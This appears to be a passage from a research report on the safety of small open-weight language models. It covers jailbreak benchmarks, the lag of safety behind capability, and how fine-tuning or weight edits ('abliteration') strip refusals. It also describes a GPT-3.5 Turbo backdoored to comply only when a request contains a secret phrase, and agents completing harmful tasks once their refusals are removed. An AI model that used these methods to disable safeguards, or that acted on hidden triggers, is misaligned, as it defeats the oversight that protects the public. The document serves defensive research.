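HELM's main score uses plain requests, and model rankings can change once researchers add jailbreaks. Kaiyom and colleagues found that scores fell by an average of 25.9 per cent when they added the GCG strings, but GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than half of its score and Llama 3 8B lost only 13 per cent. Models with equal scores on plain requests can therefore score differently under attack. The version with attacks uses only one kind of jailbreak.

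Frontier models also score close to the maximum on HELM's HarmBench test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 in June 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.98 more than a year later. The test could therefore show almost no improvement at the frontier in that time, even though the hours experts needed to jailbreak some systems increased greatly. A small model that scored 0.98 today would appear to match GPT-5 even if a determined attacker could easily break it. HELM's other tests of harmful requests leave even less room for improvement. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates of 92 to 94 per cent on three of them, compared with 67 per cent on HarmBench.

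The score also mixes different kinds of behaviour. Stewart and colleagues found that a single underlying tendency to refuse could not explain which models passed which requests. A statistical model with separate factors for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted the results much better. The first two factors correlated at 0.79, but the copyright factor correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. A quarter of the requests are about copyright, and a small model may pass those simply because it never memorised the text.

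One result from the same analysis supports pairing models by score. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but once the team matched models on overall ability, no single request clearly separated the two groups. With 81 models, the analysis could detect only large differences.

Giving credit for unclear answers could also make a very small model look as robust as a commercial system released years later. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, a HarmBench score of 0.56. GPT-2 dates from 2019, had no refusal training and can barely hold a conversation. Of its answers, 13 per cent were safe refusals, 1 per cent were harmful and 86 per cent were unclear. Each unclear answer earned half a point. The score fell to 0.08 when the study discounted it for unclear answers.

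### Other tests of the second premise

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks on more than 120 models, including small open ones and frontier systems. Its jailbreak score combines published exploits, ciphers and PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B scored 98.8. Among the commercial systems, which had their filters on, a Claude 4.5 model scored 98.5, GPT-5 90.2, Gemini 3 70.4 and GPT-4o 51.4.

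GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the security company F5 was already testing Qwen3.5 models in May 2026. On this test, a model that runs on a laptop beat GPT-5 within about nine months of GPT-5's release, which is no longer than the usual capability lag. But all three attacks in the test date from 2023, so Alibaba had years to train against them. The same model did badly against *JailBound*, a newer attack.

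MLCommons' earlier *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which grades systems on their responses to plain requests, also found small models close behind frontier models, or even ahead. Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, got "Very Good", the same as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 8B got "Good", the same as GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The grades are broad, so models with the same grade could differ noticeably.

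The hospital robot study by Nakao and Takemoto found a much larger gap. The median open model violated safety rules in response to 72.8 per cent of harmful commands, compared with 23.7 per cent for the median proprietary model. These figures do not show how many months separate the two groups. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3 per cent, was the only proprietary model that did about as badly as the worst open models. Most of the open models were therefore safer than at least one older proprietary model.

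The second premise has little direct support. Tests that compare small and frontier models mostly use plain requests or old jailbreaks, and the best small models do well on them. Frontier models' greatest strength is resisting long, skilled attacks. The safety lag could be much longer for those attacks, but no published study has run them on both small and frontier models.

### Comparing the two delays

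Even with better data, the third premise would be hard to satisfy. A capability test can stay the same for years, but attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, so a system's robustness can fall without any change to the system.

The choice of attacks also affects the measured safety lag. Jailbreaks that became public between two releases favour the later model, because only its developer could train against them. In a lag calculation, the small model is always the later one, so these attacks make the lag look shorter than it is. Using only attacks that appeared after both releases would avoid this.

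Researchers should also measure both lags against the same frontier system. A capability lag measured against GPT-5 and a safety lag measured against Claude 2.1 would cover different periods, so comparing them would reveal little about whether safety lags more.

### If robustness does not rise steadily

A lag is well defined only if the frontier keeps improving. Capability mostly does, but robustness can fall from one version to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that robustness rose clearly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell back in the next minor release. A small model could therefore be ahead of the newest version but behind the one before it. Robustness can also fall between versions of small models, as Gemma's uneven record shows.

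Frontier systems from the same period also differ far more in safety than in capability. This table combines Epoch's capability data with HELM's HarmBench scores.

| Model | Released | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | HarmBench on HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 59 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69 | 0.98 |

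Grok 4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench and GPT-5 scored 0.98, although they came out a month apart and differ by one point in capability. Llama 3 8B scored higher than both Grok 4 and Gemini, which were released about a year or more after it. Its score comes from an earlier version of the leaderboard with fewer requests, which could explain its small lead over Gemini but is very unlikely to explain its lead over Grok. A small model can therefore be far behind one frontier system and well ahead of another released at about the same time.

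The formula uses the earliest date on which any frontier system reached a given level, so it always gives a single answer. For capability, that answer describes the frontier as a whole because the leading system is usually close to its rivals, but for robustness it describes only the most careful developer.

Frontier robustness does seem to have improved over several years. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found a large difference between earlier and later generations. o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average attack success rates, at about 17 per cent. A safety lag of several years might therefore be visible in the data. But if the safety and capability lags differed by only a few months, which is the scale of most measured capability lags, the difference would be hard to distinguish from variation between versions.

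### If robustness follows spending

Small models may instead be easier to jailbreak because many of their developers choose to spend little on safety. If so, the gap would not close with time alone.

Small models released within months of each other differ too much in safety for a shared lag behind frontier models to explain. *SafetyFlow* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, released in February 2025, gave harmful answers 5.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 12.1 per cent for Qwen3 8B (May), 17.2 per cent for Gemma 3 12B (March) and 37.9 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-Z1-9B (April), all of which are larger than Phi-4-mini.

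HELM's averages show a similar pattern among closed models. Stewart and colleagues report an average of 0.866 for OpenAI's 21 models and 0.889 for Anthropic's 11. For all 48 closed models to average 0.776, those from other developers must have averaged between about 0.52 and 0.63, depending on how the team classed OpenAI's two open models. That range is slightly to moderately above the open models' average of 0.507. Much of the apparent advantage of closed models therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

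*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* similarly attributes DeepSeek's weakness to many of the company's open models relying on supervised fine-tuning with little further safety training. It concludes that robustness depends partly on how thoroughly developers do safety training and whether they keep it up.

Safety could lag more than capability even if the spending explanation is correct. Capability also costs money, but a developer can get some of it cheaply by training a small model on a larger model's answers, which often weakens refusals. In a related case, Deniz and colleagues report that distillation cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. If cheap methods transfer capability well and safety badly, small models will tend to gain capability first. This would lengthen the safety lag, although a developer could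 still shorten it by adding safety examples.

### If the safeguards stay with the operator

Monitoring, classifiers and user bans stay with the operator, so part of a frontier system's protection never reaches anyone who downloads a model.

Suppose that filters stop a share *b* of the harmful answers that the model would otherwise give. Then

ASR of the system = ASR of the model × (1 − *b*)

In another invented example, a frontier model has an ASR of 30 per cent and filters that stop 95 per cent of its harmful answers, so the system's ASR is 1.5 per cent. A small model with an ASR of 30 per cent would have no safety lag behind the frontier model itself. But to match the filtered system, its ASR would have to fall by a factor of 20 through training alone.

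Many published scores for frontier models measure the model together with its provider's filters. Deniz and colleagues left the commercial filters on because users encounter the models that way. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard ranking models on harmful answers, gives a prompt a harm score of 0 if the provider's filter blocks it. Using such scores to measure a safety lag means comparing a small model's training with all of a company's defences.

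The MLCommons grades are rare evidence of how much filters contribute. Mistral's Ministral 8B and the much larger Mistral Large both got "Fair" on their own and "Good", one grade higher, with output moderation. A business can therefore close some of the gap by adding a filter, but that part of the gap will remain for someone misusing a model at home, however much time passes.

### Data that would decide between the readings

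A direct test would run the same attacks on the best small models and the main frontier systems from each half-year since 2023. The attacks should be newer than every model in the test, and some should adapt to the model's replies. Where developers allow it, researchers should test the frontier models with and without their filters.

If small models from most developers matched the frontier's earlier safety scores after a fairly constant delay, the gap would be a lag, and comparing it with the capability lag would show whether safety trails more. If scores rose and fell between versions by more than they usually gain in a year, a lag of a few months would have no clear meaning. If models released at the same time differed mainly by developer, and those differences tracked the amount of safety training, spending on that training would explain the gap better than a lag would. If most of the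 gap disappeared when the frontier models' filters were turned off, it would mostly be due to small open models having no operator to run such filters.

Some of these data already exist. HELM publishes its results for every request, so researchers could calculate the lag on plain requests for all of its small models. It also lists two of IBM's Granite 4.0 models both with and without IBM's Guardian filter, which would help separate the effect of filters from that of training. Results for strong, recent jailbreaks on the same models are still missing.

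Researchers can test old small models at any time because their weights stay in circulation, but companies withdraw old frontier systems from service. A team that wants to measure how far small models lag behind the frontier systems of 2026 in safety therefore has to run jailbreak attacks on those systems while they are available and save the responses, so that later judges can score small models and frontier systems by the same standard.

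## How easily refusals are removed by changing the weights

An attack success rate (ASR) describes a model as its developer released it, but anyone who downloads the model can also tamper with its weights. A model's tamper resistance is the extent to which its refusals survive tampering while its other abilities stay intact. The definition includes those other abilities because a model that tampering has reduced to nonsense is useless to an attacker, even though it never refuses.

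A model can resist jailbreaks well and have almost no tamper resistance. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, sent HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 7 per cent of them when asked plainly and 11 per cent when they supplied the first words of each answer, a simple attack that doesn't change the weights. After they edited the weights, without any training, the rate was 97 per cent. That figure counts a request if any of 96 differently edited copies answered it, so a single copy would score lower. A model can also resist tampering well and jailbreaks poorly, because training that makes refusals hard to remove does not teach a model to recognise a disguised request.

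### Ten harmful examples

Soon after companies began letting outsiders fine-tune chat models, researchers found that fine-tuning could easily remove refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used small sets of harmful requests paired with harmful answers to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

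| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples to remove its refusals cost less than $0.20. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model to refuse, so removing refusals takes far less effort than teaching them.

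The team wrote the ten obedience examples to teach the models to do whatever the user says. They contained nothing harmful, yet they worked about as well on GPT-3.5 Turbo as the harmful examples did. (The table gives the highest rate over several lengths of training.) A company that screens its customers' training data for harmful text would therefore miss the obedience examples.

### Refusals lost by accident

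The last two rows of the table involve no attacker. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers, which many people use to customise a model. Training on them removed fewer refusals than the deliberate attacks did, but someone building an ordinary product would have no reason to expect it to remove any.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines which harmless training data weaken refusals. It tests seven chat models, trained mostly with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 training runs, Dolly in 18 and a collection of programming instructions in 15. The median increases in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Data for a single narrow task mostly changed compliance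 by only a few points. The exception was a set of school mathematics problems, which raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B.

The difference may arise because general instruction data pair requests of every kind with immediate compliance, while mathematics problems look nothing like harmful requests. The OLMo result shows that this pattern does not always hold. Runs with the same model and data but different random seeds also differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a developer cannot rely on someone else's result.

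In the paper, the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones after the refusals had weakened. Similarly, Yong and Bach found reasoning models that complied with requests they could correctly classify as unsafe. In both cases, training broke the link between recognising harm and refusing but left the recognition mostly intact.

### Refusals in the opening words

Safety training seems to act mainly on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests. To see how far the effect of training reached, they compared chat models with the base models from which they came. For each position in a harmful answer, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models'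 predictions:

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) × ln(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability the chat model gives *w* as the next token, *q*(*w*) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. *D* is zero when their probabilities are identical. For both Llama and Gemma, *D* was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

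The team also ran the experiment in reverse, by making base models begin their answers with a refusal phrase. Llama 2 7B's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of requests without the phrase and to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent with it, depending on the wording. Models learn in pre-training that a text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can make a model look safe by teaching it only a few opening words.

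Safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. People who write training examples hardly ever include a harmful answer that turns into a refusal halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, few harmful continuations are left to penalise.

Fine-tuning removes refusals quickly for the same reason. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for each token *y* in the training answers is

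loss = −ln *p*(*y*)

The loss on a token is larger when the model gives that token a lower probability. Suppose a chat model gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.1 per cent, and a word later in the answer a probability of 50 per cent. The losses are 6.9 and 0.7, so training has the strongest effect on the first word, where the refusal occurs. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured this pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat as they trained it on 100 harmful examples. Its ASR rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two training steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

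Developers can train models to refuse even after an answer has begun harmfully. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then return to a refusal, which improved robustness to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as ordinary DPO, summed over the answer, and that much of the gain came well after the opening. These models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the first words of an answer. Fine-tuning is harder to resist, because an attacker can train on whole answers and continue until the refusals are gone.

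### A direction for refusal

Researchers treat the activations at one layer of a model, which are a list of numbers, as a point in a space with many dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests produce points in different regions of this space, and researchers can compute the direction from the average harmless point to the average harmful one. In a 2024 study of 13 chat models, summarised in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), Arditi and colleagues found that adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse, and removing it suppressed their refusals.

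An attacker can permanently remove a model's refusals by editing its weights without fine-tuning, a method practitioners call abliteration. The edit can have very little effect on the model's other abilities. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, one such edit lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.0 to 67.0.

In some models, refusal depends on more than a single direction. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that reasoning models also refuse through the reasoning they write before answering. When the researchers shifted a model's activations towards compliance but kept its original reasoning, that reasoning partly preserved the refusal. This effect shrank when the model wrote new reasoning under the same shift, as a tampered model would in normal use, so it is only a weak obstacle to an attacker. Other studies have found several refusal directions in one model, though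 Young points out that this does not prove an attacker has to remove them all.

### Newer releases

If newer safety training spread refusals more widely through a model, abliteration should remove fewer of them. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. He edited every model with several methods, giving each the same limited search, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused.

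Methods that remove directions left the newer model in each pair with between 1 point fewer and 37 points more refusals than the older one. A method that optimises the edit without looking for a direction left it with between 26 points fewer and 34 points more. Only one increase, for OLMo under direction removal, clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Young concludes that refusals have not become uniformly harder to remove. He ran the optimising method only once on each model, and an attacker who searched for longer might remove more refusals from any of them.

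Mitra found Gemma 4 31B harder to jailbreak than any earlier Gemma generation, but this progress did not carry over reliably to tampering with the weights. After direction removal, Gemma 4 31B kept more refusals overall than Gemma 2 27B only because it kept more on requests for malicious code. It kept fewer on the public collections of harmful requests.

### TamperBench

Researchers long had no standard test for tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026, first circulated in 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open model whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*, and ran it on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters. These included base models, post-trained models and five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct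 that other teams had trained to resist attacks.

The benchmark has nine kinds of tampering:

- Two train the model on harmless text, to imitate accidental damage.
- Three train it on harmful answers, either by changing all of the weights, by using LoRA or by using a language other than English.
- Three use "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular kind of jailbreak wording.
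- One leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt.

An attacker can try many versions of an attack and keep the best, so the team did the same. For each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, they ran 40 trials with different training settings. (They made an exception for the attack on internal representations, which was too expensive to search.) They discarded trials that cost the model more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the most harmful of the rest. If *M* is the original model and *M*′ a tampered version, the result is

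harmfulness = the highest StrongREJECT score of any *M*′ for which MMLU-Pro(*M*′) ≥ 0.9 × MMLU-Pro(*M*)

StrongREJECT scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are more harmful.

All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. For ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, but the six attacks that trained on harmful data differed little, with average scores across all models between 0.76 and 0.84. The attack on internal representations did much less damage to the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, perhaps partly because it had no search.

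Averaged over the malicious attacks, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.85. The tampered versions refused 10 per cent of the requests, and their answers got 4.82 out of 5 for being specific and 4.75 for being convincing. Putting these averages into the StrongREJECT formula, after rescaling the two ratings, gives

(1 − 0.10) × (0.955 + 0.938) / 2 = 0.85

The few remaining refusals therefore account for about two-thirds of the shortfall from a perfect score. When the models answered, their answers scored close to the maximum for completeness.

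The limit on lost ability rules out attacks that score as harmful but leave the model much less capable. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3 8B with the highest StrongREJECT score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The absolute scores also depend on the judge. GPT-4o mini, which produced the figures above, gave Llama 3 8B Instruct an average of 0.85, while a smaller judge trained for StrongREJECT gave it 0.76, although the two largely agreed on which models were worse.

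### Small and large models

Small models do not lose their refusals more easily than large ones. Hossain and colleagues repeated some of the attacks on two larger models, with these results:

| Family | Tampering | 8B | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Training on harmful answers | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
| Qwen3 | Jailbreak-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32B) |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Training on harmful answers | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |

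The larger models scored about as high or higher even though the team gave them only 30 trials each, so these results don't suggest that size protects a model. Nor do they show that larger models are worse, because two models are too few and the training data for the harmful-answer attack differed between the two sizes.

Very small models can look resistant when they are only less capable. After tampering, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B averaged 0.76 and that of Qwen3 8B averaged 0.84. They refused at similar rates, 12 and 10 per cent, so most of the difference came from the smaller model's vaguer and less convincing answers.

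The effect of abliteration shows no clear trend with model size either. Kuo and colleagues used it to raise the ASR of Llama models to 68 per cent at 1 billion parameters, 59 per cent at 3 billion and 85 per cent at 8 billion. When they also supplied the first words of each answer, the rates were 80, 89 and 86 per cent. They used HarmBench's judge, which counts an attempt to comply even if the answer is poor, so a model's lack of ability should have lowered these rates less than it lowers StrongREJECT scores.

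The very smallest models seem to be more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and larger models gain more from each example of safety training. Larger models lose both advantages once an attacker changes the weights. The remaining difference is the hardware required, since fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes far more memory than an ordinary PC has.

### Opposite results for Llama 3 and Qwen3

Hossain and colleagues found that post-trained Qwen3 models resisted tampering better than their base models, as might be expected, since post-training teaches a model to refuse. They found the reverse in Llama 3. The table gives the smaller judge's average scores over the malicious attacks, where higher means more harmful.

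| Parameters | Qwen3 base | Qwen3 post-trained | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 | – | – |
| 1 billion | – | – | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 | – | – |
| 3 billion | – | – | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 | – | – |
| 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Llama's result mostly reflects how well the models follow instructions, not how often they refuse. At 8 billion parameters, the tampered base and Instruct versions both refused 10 per cent of the time, and the Instruct version's answers were slightly better. The base versions of Llama tend to continue a prompt instead of answering it, and they still did this to some extent after tampering. Meta's post-training had taught the Instruct models to follow instructions well, and they kept this skill after losing most of their refusals.

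In Qwen3, some refusals did survive tampering. At 4 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini's grading gave the base model an average score of 0.84 after tampering and the post-trained model 0.76. The base model refused 9 per cent of requests and the post-trained model 15 per cent. Had both refused 9 per cent, the StrongREJECT formula would give the post-trained model about 0.81, so refusals account for around 60 per cent of the gap and weaker answers for the rest. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates were nearly equal, at 11 and 10 per cent.

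Neither family gives developers much they can use. Alibaba has not published the details of Qwen3's safety training that might explain why some refusals survived, and even the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model had a worst score of 0.85.

### Agents

TamperBench scores written answers, but people increasingly use models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether removing the refusal direction also stops agents from refusing. It uses AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, on four families of open models with different architectures.

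The models refused between 29 and 85 per cent of the tasks before the change and between 0 and 3 per cent afterwards. Their general knowledge and accuracy in calling tools stayed largely the same. In three of the four families, the models also kept their resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

GPT-OSS-120B, which is too large to count as a small model, had the highest rate of completed harmful tasks, at 73 per cent. The fall in refusals applies more readily to small models than this completion rate does, because abliteration works at every size that Kuo and colleagues tested, while a smaller model would probably complete fewer tasks. The starting figures also matter, since at least one of these models accepted 71 per cent of the harmful tasks before anyone changed its weights.

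### Defences built into the weights

Some defences work by controlling how fine-tuning happens, or by repairing a model afterwards. They are no use for open weights, because the attacker does the fine-tuning and will leave them out. The developer of an open model has to build any protection into the weights before release. Researchers have tried several approaches:

- **TAR** simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training. After each simulated attack, it adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model would still prefer to refuse.
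- **SEAM** tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the model until the weight changes that would improve harmful answers point in the opposite direction to those that would improve useful ones.
- **Circuit breakers** disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful answers.
- **ReFAT** simulates the removal of refusals during training, so that the model learns to refuse without relying on a single direction.

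A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers of defences against harmful training often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result in independent tests was several hundred.

In TamperBench, circuit breakers and ReFAT left Llama 3 8B Instruct with about the same refusal rate after malicious tampering as the undefended model. TAR raised that rate from 10 to 38 per cent and lowered the worst score by 0.12, to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and more lenient marking raised the score to 24 per cent.

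The team also trained 21 defended models by applying seven defences to three 8-billion-parameter models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10 per cent, and the average score for malicious tampering was still at least 0.70.

A weak defence may still help against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack that used little training and in which only 2 per cent of the data were harmful. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this experiment still scored at least 0.82. Defences like Booster could be useful against accidental damage, or for a company that controls how much its customers can train, but someone with the weights can train for longer.

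Another weakness of TAR and SEAM is that they were designed to resist only fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues attacked defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B with both fine-tuning and abliteration. They also tested their own defense, ART, which simulates abliteration during training. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
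|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each method helps mainly against the kind of attack its developers simulated. TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 points. ART lowered the success rate of abliteration by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Even with both defences, the more successful attack worked on two-thirds of the requests. ReFAT fits the same pattern. Young cites a result in which training against the removal of refusals cut the success rate of that attack on Llama 3 8B from 53 to 10 per cent, but ReFAT made no visible difference to refusals when Hossain and colleagues used fine-tuning.

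Abliteration success rates this high depend on trying many edits per request, though a few may be enough. On HarmBench, a single edit chosen in advance broke SEAM on 8 per cent of requests, while the best of five edits broke it on 90 per cent.

The figures for TAR are less certain than the others. In a separate experiment on the same model and collection, Kuo and colleagues report an abliteration rate of 26 per cent for TAR, far below the 83 per cent in the table. For HarmBench, they give both 33 and 77 per cent for what they describe as the same search. TAR may therefore resist abliteration quite well or hardly at all, depending on how it was trained and tested. It also had a clear drawback in these tests, as the TAR model answered 29 per cent of HarmBench's plain requests, four times as many as the undefended model.

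Defences against tampering also make models less useful for ordinary requests. ART made a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model refuse 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none. A company choosing a small model for a product would notice these refusals long before any benefit against tampering.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

A company that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers keeps the weights, so it can use defences that the developer of an open model cannot. It can screen the training data, add refusal examples, limit the amount of training, test the finished model and filter its answers.

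The 2023 results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show that a provider can have these options and still use them poorly. OpenAI already screened training data, but its system flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues submitted. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harm rating. However, neither GPT-4 nor any moderation tool the team tried flagged the ten examples of obedience.

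Adding refusal examples to the customer's data worked better. The table shows the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the top harm rating after training on each mixture.

| Customer's data | No refusal examples added | With refusal examples added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| 10 examples of obedience | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 added) |

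In every case, the model remained less safe than it was before the customer's training. The improvement was smallest for Alpaca, the only harmless dataset of the three, and adding 1,000 examples helped no more than adding 500.

Testing a model after fine-tuning can also fail to reveal that its refusals have been weakened. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of test requests without the phrase, close to the original model's 1.8 per cent, but to 63.3 per cent of requests with it. A company that ran the usual safety tests would probably have approved the model.

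These figures are for one service as it stood in 2023. The team told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing, and OpenAI may have blocked them since. Hossain and colleagues cite later work in which harmful training data again got past the moderation of closed services.

Even if screening and testing both fail, the company keeps the weights, so every customer request to the fine-tuned model still passes through its filters and monitors, and it can withdraw the model if it detects misuse. Meta cannot withdraw a tampered copy of Llama on a private machine, and has no way of knowing that the copy exists.

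## What a small model can do once it complies

Tampering can make a small model answer almost any request, but the answers may still be wrong or useless. An attack success rate (ASR) measures how willing a model is to help, while the harm it can do also depends on its ability. For any set of harmful requests,

share answered usefully = ASR × share of those answers that are correct and useful

Suppose that attacks on a small model have an ASR of 60 per cent on difficult requests, and that 15 per cent of those answers are useful. For a frontier model, suppose the figures are 5 and 90 per cent. The small model then gives useful help on 9 per cent of the requests and the frontier model on 4.5 per cent. In this invented example, the small model's ASR is twelve times as high, but it gives useful help only twice as often.

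### Why weak refusals might matter less in small models

The argument for worrying less about small models has three steps:

1. To cause serious harm, an attacker needs correct help that is hard to find elsewhere.
2. Small models know less and reason less well than frontier models, so they can rarely give such help.
3. A small model's weak refusals therefore add little danger, however high its ASR.

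The first step applies much better to weapons development and advanced hacking than to harassment, scams or disinformation. Someone who wants a thousand abusive messages needs speed more than expertise, and a model running on a phone can be fast enough.

Very small models also do fairly well on requests of moderate difficulty. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored not far below the 8-billion-parameter one on StrongREJECT. But StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that seem specific and convincing, so a wrong answer that sounds confident can score well. Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether jailbroken models answer correctly.

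### The jailbreak tax

One solution is to wrap a jailbreak around harmless test questions and see how many the model still gets right. If *A* is its usual accuracy and *A*ⱼ its accuracy under the jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

tax = (*A* − *A*ⱼ) / *A*

A model whose accuracy falls from 60 to 40 per cent pays a tax of one third.

Anthropic measured this tax in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) by applying 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and testing them on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly about biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the rest included role play, false instructions and machine-optimised text. Most of the 28 came from experienced people attacking Anthropic's deployed safeguards. A real attacker would look for the wording that gets the best answers, so the team tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the highest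 score for each combination of jailbreak and benchmark.

Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 per cent, or 7.1 points. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark.

Much of the difference came from the ciphers. In the answers the team read from three of the models, accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model had decoded the question correctly. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more. Role play and false instructions lowered Haiku's accuracy far more than that of the larger models, which mostly lost less than 10 per cent. GCG's machine-optimised strings barely reduced accuracy at any level of capability.

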